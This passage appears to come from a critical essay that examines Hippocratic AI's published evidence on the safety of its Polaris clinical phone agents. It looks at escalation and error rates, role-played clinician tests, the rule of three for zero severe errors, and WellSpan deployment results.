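The first two rows are shares of connected calls, or those that reach the patient. In *Introducing Polaris 4*, Mukherjee (2025) attributed an escalation rate below 1% to the "unprecedented accuracy" of the clinical models. But a low escalation rate can't show accuracy by itself, since a system that never passed a call to a human would have a rate of zero.

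The error rate is more informative, but the 2026 paper doesn't define an escalation error or separate missed escalations from unnecessary ones. The rate is probably also a share of connected calls, because the error rates for lab values, medicines and escalation add up to 0.085%, close to the 0.1% of connected calls that the company says contained any error.

On that assumption, 100,000 connected calls in August would have produced 770 escalations and 70 escalation errors. If all 70 errors were missed escalations and all 770 escalations were warranted, 840 patients needed a human and the system missed 70, or 8.3%. If all the errors were needless escalations, it missed nobody, but about 9% of the escalations wasted a nurse's time. If the errors were split evenly, it missed 35 of the 770 patients who needed a human, or 4.5%. An error rate of 0.07% is compatible with all three cases because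 the vast majority of calls don't need a human.

The same worst-case calculation for June gives 320 patients missed out of 3,720, or 8.6%. The error rate fell by more than three quarters, but escalations fell by almost the same proportion, so the share of patients missed might hardly have changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the fall in escalations partly to fewer needless ones, which is hard to reconcile with their error rates. If needless escalations count as errors, June had at most 320 of them per 100,000 calls, and at least 3,080 patients needed a human, compared with at most 840 in August. Patients' health doesn't improve that much in two months, so either the calls changed or the company changed its standard for who needs a human. If needless escalations don't count as errors, the company's explanation works, but then all 70 of August's errors were missed escalations, and 8.3%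 is the lowest possible share of patients missed, not the highest.

The mix of calls quite plausibly changed. WellSpan's agents, for example, answered questions about opening hours and parking, and adding many calls like that would lower the escalation and error rates by the same proportion without improving the system's triage. The paper doesn't report the mix of calls alongside these rates. Such calls can't explain all of the decline, though, because the error rate for lab values fell much further, from 0.06% to 0.005%.

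The paper also reports that the primary model alone had an escalation error rate of 7.4%, about 100 times that of the full system. This is good evidence that the specialist models help. But if fewer than 1% of those calls needed a human, most of the primary model's errors must have been needless escalations, and the full system may have improved on it largely by avoiding those.

The company classed all of the full system's errors as "no harm". That is reassuring if reviewers found out what happened to the patients afterwards, because a transcript can show that an agent should have called a nurse but not whether the patient later got worse. Hippocratic AI could settle most of these questions by publishing the numbers of missed and needless escalations for each type of call. It probably has this data, since its clinicians already review calls for errors.

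## What the safety tests and deployments show

Hippocratic AI has hired thousands of nurses and physicians to play patients in test calls, and it reviews calls with real patients. The test calls are better evidence of the quality of an agent's advice. The company has so far published little about what happens to patients, which only the real calls can show.

### The 2024 test

For the first large test, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians, all licensed in the US. Each received a patient's background and a reason for the call, talked with Polaris by phone, and filled in a survey that included a question about how much harm the medical advice could do. The results cover about 3,475 conversations. Sixty of the nurses, chosen at random, also played patients in calls with human nurses, who had the same background information and goals as Polaris.

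| Who gave the advice, and who rated it | Nothing incorrect | Incorrect but harmless | Could do minor harm | Could do severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurses, rated by nurses | 81.16% | 14.72% | 4.12% | 0.00% |
| Polaris, rated by nurses | 96.94% | 1.74% | 1.28% | 0.04% |
| Polaris, rated by physicians | 96.20% | 2.19% | 1.46% | 0.15% |

Most of the gap between 81% and 97% comes from harmless mistakes. The nurse raters judged that 4.12% of human nurses' advice and 1.32% of Polaris's could do some harm, which is still a threefold difference in Polaris's favour.

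Nobody rated any advice as potentially fatal. The severe-harm ratings favour the human nurses, but they are too few to show whether Polaris or the nurses made more dangerous mistakes. The percentages fit a single severe rating in about 685 calls with physicians and another in about 2,800 calls with nurses. The paper doesn't give the number of calls with human nurses. If each of the 60 testers made five, that would be 300 calls, and nurses who gave severely harmful advice once in every 1,000 calls would probably give none in 300.

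The testers also knew whether they were talking with a machine, which could have made them stricter or more lenient. The researchers excluded people whose initial conversations lasted under 20 turns, or about four minutes. This removes testers who weren't trying, but it could also remove those whose calls ended early because the system failed.

Testers found nothing wrong in 97% of whole calls, but Polaris did worse when the researchers tested particular skills with prepared cases. It still usually beat the nurses. It responded correctly to 89% of over-the-counter medicines that a patient's condition ruled out, compared with 46% for nurses, and scored 80% against their 63% on how medicines affect lab results. It checked prescription doses correctly in 94% of cases, slightly behind GPT-4's 97%. Most calls probably didn't contain a hard case, so the average across calls can hide poor performance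 on the rare difficult ones.

### The validation study

The company then ran a much larger study, published in 2025 as the preprint *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, in which 6,234 clinicians evaluated more than 307,000 calls with four successive versions of the system. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, wrote in a post of the same name that this method allows over 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot", so the safety of most calls depends on it.

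The review had three tiers:

1. Clinicians talked with the agent and flagged anything that worried them.
2. The company's own nurses reviewed the flagged calls and judged how serious each error was.
3. Physicians decided the complex cases.

The callers were clinicians, not patients, despite "real-world" in the title. In Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3*, Shah describes hiring them to make "test calls". The company's *Clinical Research* page wrongly describes the same calls as "real patient calls".

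According to the preprint, the share of advice that was correct rose from about 80% before Polaris to 96.79% in Polaris 1, 98.75% in Polaris 2 and 99.38% in Polaris 3. The share that risked severe harm went from 0.06% to 0.10% and then to 0.00%. In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues cited the preprint but gave somewhat different figures.

| | 2025 preprint | Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
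| Calls | Over 307,000 | 306,965 |
| Clinicians | 6,234 | 6,527 |
| Correct advice, final version | 99.38% | 99.58% |
| Risk of minor harm, final version | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Risk of severe harm, early version | 0.06% | 0.33% |
| Risk of severe harm, final version | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The differences may come from a later analysis of the same calls, but the 2026 paper doesn't explain them. Some are large. For example, the paper elsewhere reports a correct-advice rate of 93.23% for Polaris 1, which means about twice as many errors as the preprint reported.

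Both accounts agree that the system improved a great deal, which is believable because the company used the errors that clinicians found to fix each version. The final error rate is less certain. The nurses and physicians in the upper tiers saw only the calls that a tester had flagged, so errors that the tester didn't notice weren't counted. A nurse can notice a wrong dose fairly easily, but it is harder to notice that the agent failed to ask a question it should have asked.

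### How much zero severe errors can prove

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the fall to 0.00% as "complete elimination of severe harm risk". No finite number of calls can show that. If severe errors occur at a rate of *p* per call, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this chance drops to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. After *n* calls without a severe error, then, the true rate could still be as high as:

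**95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With all 306,965 calls as *n*, the limit is about 98 severe errors per 10 million calls.

But that figure is too favourable, because testers did find severe errors in the earlier versions, and only calls with the final version belong in the sum. The paper doesn't say how many there were, but its margin of error gives a clue. The 95% interval for correct advice runs from 99.53% to 99.63%, or 0.05 percentage points either side of 99.58%. The usual formula for such an interval then gives:

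**n ≈ 1.96² × 0.9958 × 0.0042 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 64,000**

With 64,000 calls, the limit is about 470 severe errors per 10 million calls, or roughly one in 21,000. Because the published interval is rounded, the limit could be from about 380 to 570 per 10 million.

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But the calculation assumes that testers notice every severe error and that test calls resemble real ones. If either assumption is wrong, the true rate could be above the limit.

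In the conference talk *200 Million Patient Interactions Later*, Muppalla (2026), Hippocratic AI's head of AI engineering, estimated that it takes about 450 tests to have a 99% chance of catching an error that occurs 1% of the time. By the same formula, it would take about 460,000 tests to have the same chance of catching an error that occurs once in 100,000 calls.

Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports more than 775,000 test calls so far. The company's results cover six versions of Polaris. A new version can make mistakes that the old one didn't, so tests of an earlier version are weaker evidence about a later one than the same number of new tests would be.

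### Errors in live calls

Live calls could provide a large enough sample, which testing can't. If 10 million calls with patients contained no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would fall to 3 per 10 million. But a record of no severe errors supports that limit only if the company would have detected any that occurred.

In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that Polaris had handled more than 10 million real patient calls with a "clinical safety score" of 99.9%. For Polaris 4, they reported no clinical error in 99.9% of connected calls and only harmless errors in the rest. Muppalla claimed "zero significant safety incidents" in 200 million interactions, but didn't define an incident or explain how the company looks for one.

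The company checks live calls in two main ways. Language models trained on clinicians' judgements score every call, and the company later reviews transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports. The paper says licensed nurses and physicians assessed the safety results, but doesn't say how many live calls they read or how the company chose those calls. The company's check on form-filling is much clearer. Human reviewers rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of calls and found at least one mistake in about 0.5% of them. Many of those mistakes would have had no medical importance, but the clinical error rate needs to be measured with the same kind of random sample.

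Reviewers can miss mishearings when they read transcripts, because a transcript contains what the system heard. If the system mishears the name of a medicine and gives sound advice about the wrong one, the transcript looks fine. For the previous speech recogniser, Pennic reported a rate of misheard medicines and symptoms about 12 times the clinical error rate reported for Polaris 4. The agent may have cleared up most of these mishearings by asking again, but reviewers would need the audio to be sure.

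Counting errors per connected call also makes the error rate look lower, because many people hang up early and a call that ends after the greeting is unlikely to contain bad medical advice. An error rate per completed medical conversation would be more useful to a hospital.

The company's claim of no severe harm is ambiguous. In tests, advice counts as severe harm if a clinician thought it could cause such harm. In live use, Becker's Healthcare and the company report "zero severe harm or death events", which sounds like a count of what happened to people. Many of the people the agents phone are old and ill, so some will die soon after a call whatever the agent says. The company hasn't said that it routinely checks later medical records to see whether a call contributed to a death.

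### WellSpan and health outcomes

The most detailed account of live use comes from WellSpan, a Pennsylvania health system whose agent, Ana, had nearly 2 million conversations with patients from September 2024 to September 2025. Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the results.

Ana phoned 1,627 patients who had opted in to coaching before a colonoscopy, and 30.8% completed a full conversation. Of the 460 who rated how likely they were to recommend the service, about two-thirds gave it a 9 or 10 out of 10. In another project, Ana phoned 11,000 patients whose mammograms were normal. It reached 5,019 of them and completed conversations with 2,734, or 24.9% of those it phoned. Average satisfaction was above 9 out of 10.

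These completion rates aren't necessarily bad, since people also ignore calls from humans, but there was no human caller for comparison. The ratings are probably too high, because patients who hung up in annoyance are less likely to have given one. For the colonoscopy calls, only 28% of the patients gave a rating.

Neither project measured whether patients ended up healthier. Doctors routinely record how well a patient's bowel was prepared for a colonoscopy, so WellSpan could compare patients who got the calls with similar patients who didn't. It could also count cancelled procedures and cases of bleeding afterwards. The mammogram project is an even weaker test of safety, because everyone on the list was due to receive good news.

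With the agent Ana, WellSpan's call centres went from covering half of its primary-care practices to covering all of them. Ana handled more than half of the appointments made by phone, and fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk with it. This probably made it easier to see a doctor, which is valuable even without proof that patients' health improved.

The company's other studies also mostly measure engagement. In a study of 5,590 older adults in a kidney-care programme, a welcome call from an agent raised the share of completed calls from 46.2% to 62.4%. Mukherjee and colleagues say that this "led directly to more reliable monitoring of blood pressure", but give no blood-pressure results. In a colorectal screening project, 18.2% of Spanish-speaking patients opted in to a home stool test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. The higher rate is encouraging because hospitals often fail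 to reach Spanish-speaking patients. But agents phoned both groups, so the study doesn't compare agents with human callers, and patients who opted in did not necessarily complete the test.

Hippocratic AI also advertises a reduction in hospital readmissions among its customers. That would be a real health outcome, but the company describes no study or comparison group on the page to support the claim.

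### Who checked the evidence

Hippocratic AI's staff wrote both Polaris papers, and the company ran the validation study. The manuscript on WellSpan has authors from both WellSpan and Hippocratic AI. WellSpan has since become a co-development partner, as Pennic reported in July 2026, so it has an interest in the agents' success.

Hippocratic AI has published severe errors made by its early versions, and it would be hard to steer the judgement of more than 6,000 outside clinicians. Shah also told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that he had delayed a launch while his team tested safety. These points make deliberate distortion less likely. Drug makers also test their own products, but they usually have to register trials in advance and show regulators their data, which gives outsiders a way to catch honest mistakes as well. An outside reviewer would probably ask about the unexplained differences between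 the two accounts of the validation study.

Some customers do their own checks. Advocate Health, for example, evaluates every AI product under its own governance framework before using it. But no independent trial or audit of Hippocratic AI's agents appears to be public. Ardic (2026), a review of research on clinical AI agents in general, similarly found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. There also appears to be no public report of a patient harmed by one of Hippocratic AI's agents, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a patient who gets worse after a phone call may never connect the two.

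Outside criticism hasn't supplied the missing evidence either. Wells and Park open their report with a patient who throws a shoe at an "AI nurse" because it can't understand his accent. The nurse in the story is a fictional composite of several nurses' experiences, and the scene isn't evidence about Polaris. But it raises a fair question about the company's tests, since licensed clinicians are probably easier to understand than many patients.

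### Clinicians are not typical patients

Nurses make good testers in some ways, because they can recognise bad advice that a patient would follow and can act out an overdose without anyone being in danger. But they know the names of medicines and which symptoms matter, and they aren't frightened or short of breath. In a call that Muppalla played, a patient trying to name a medicine offered the spelling "P-R-O-Z-I-N, I guess", and the agent had to work out that this meant prazosin. Few nurses would hesitate like that unless they were following a script.

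The company's own experience supports this objection. According to its paper with Becker's Healthcare, live use exposed problems that "no amount of lab testing would have revealed". One was background television noise, which caused a 25% failure rate until engineers built a filter that cut it to under 2%. The company deserves credit for fixing the problem and publishing the number. But hundreds of thousands of test calls had missed it, so they may also have missed other things about sick people at home.

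### A nurse's call or no call

The company still uses the 2024 nurses' results when it compares Polaris with humans. Mukherjee and colleagues compare the nurses' 81.16% with 99.90% for Polaris 4 and conclude that the system surpasses clinicians on "equivalent tasks". However, the Polaris 4 figure comes from live connected calls, many of them routine, while the nurses' figure comes from role-played medical calls. Muppalla made a similar comparison, 99.89% against about 81%, and described it in terms of harm. But 81% is the share of nurses' calls with nothing incorrect, and the share with nothing harmful was 95.88%.

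A fair test would give nurses and the current version of Polaris the same calls and have reviewers read the transcripts without knowing whether a nurse or Polaris handled each one. Polaris might well outperform the nurses, because it did better in 2024, has improved since, and doesn't get tired at the end of a shift.

Calls that nobody would otherwise make are worth making if they do more good than harm. The lung-scan project found one cancer among 1,700 overdue patients, or about 5,900 per 10 million. The upper limit for severe errors in the validation study was about 470 per 10 million. The comparison is very rough, since most calls go to people at much lower risk of cancer and this patient might have come in later anyway. Still, it shows that calls can be worth making even if the error rate is at that upper limit.

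To measure the benefit properly, a hospital with a list of overdue patients could have the agent phone a random half now and the other half in three months, and compare scans, diagnoses and emergency visits between the two groups over those three months. Few patients would lose much by waiting, because most of them wouldn't otherwise have been called at all.

### From tested tasks to new ones

The preprint describes the agent it tested as focused on "patient education, follow-ups, and administrative support". The company now offers more than 1,000 specialised agents, including some for hospital inpatients. If it had spread the 775,000 test calls evenly over 1,000 agents, each would have had 775. By the rule of three, 775 calls without a severe error only rule out severe error rates above about 0.4%.

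That calculation is too harsh, because the agents share the same models. A check for ibuprofen overdoses should work about as well in a kidney-care call as in a call after surgery. Other abilities, especially judging how urgent a complaint is, depend more on the task. At WellSpan, Ana began with questions about opening hours and parking, then moved on to booking routine and acute appointments. Mukherjee and colleagues call this a "successful scope extension based on validated performance". But answering questions about parking well is not evidence that an agent can tell which callers need to see a doctor that day.

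Hippocratic AI doesn't assume that its results apply everywhere. Its agents don't handle hospice care, mental health disorders or children under two. For the tasks they do handle, a hospital should ask for results from the current version on the same task with similar patients.
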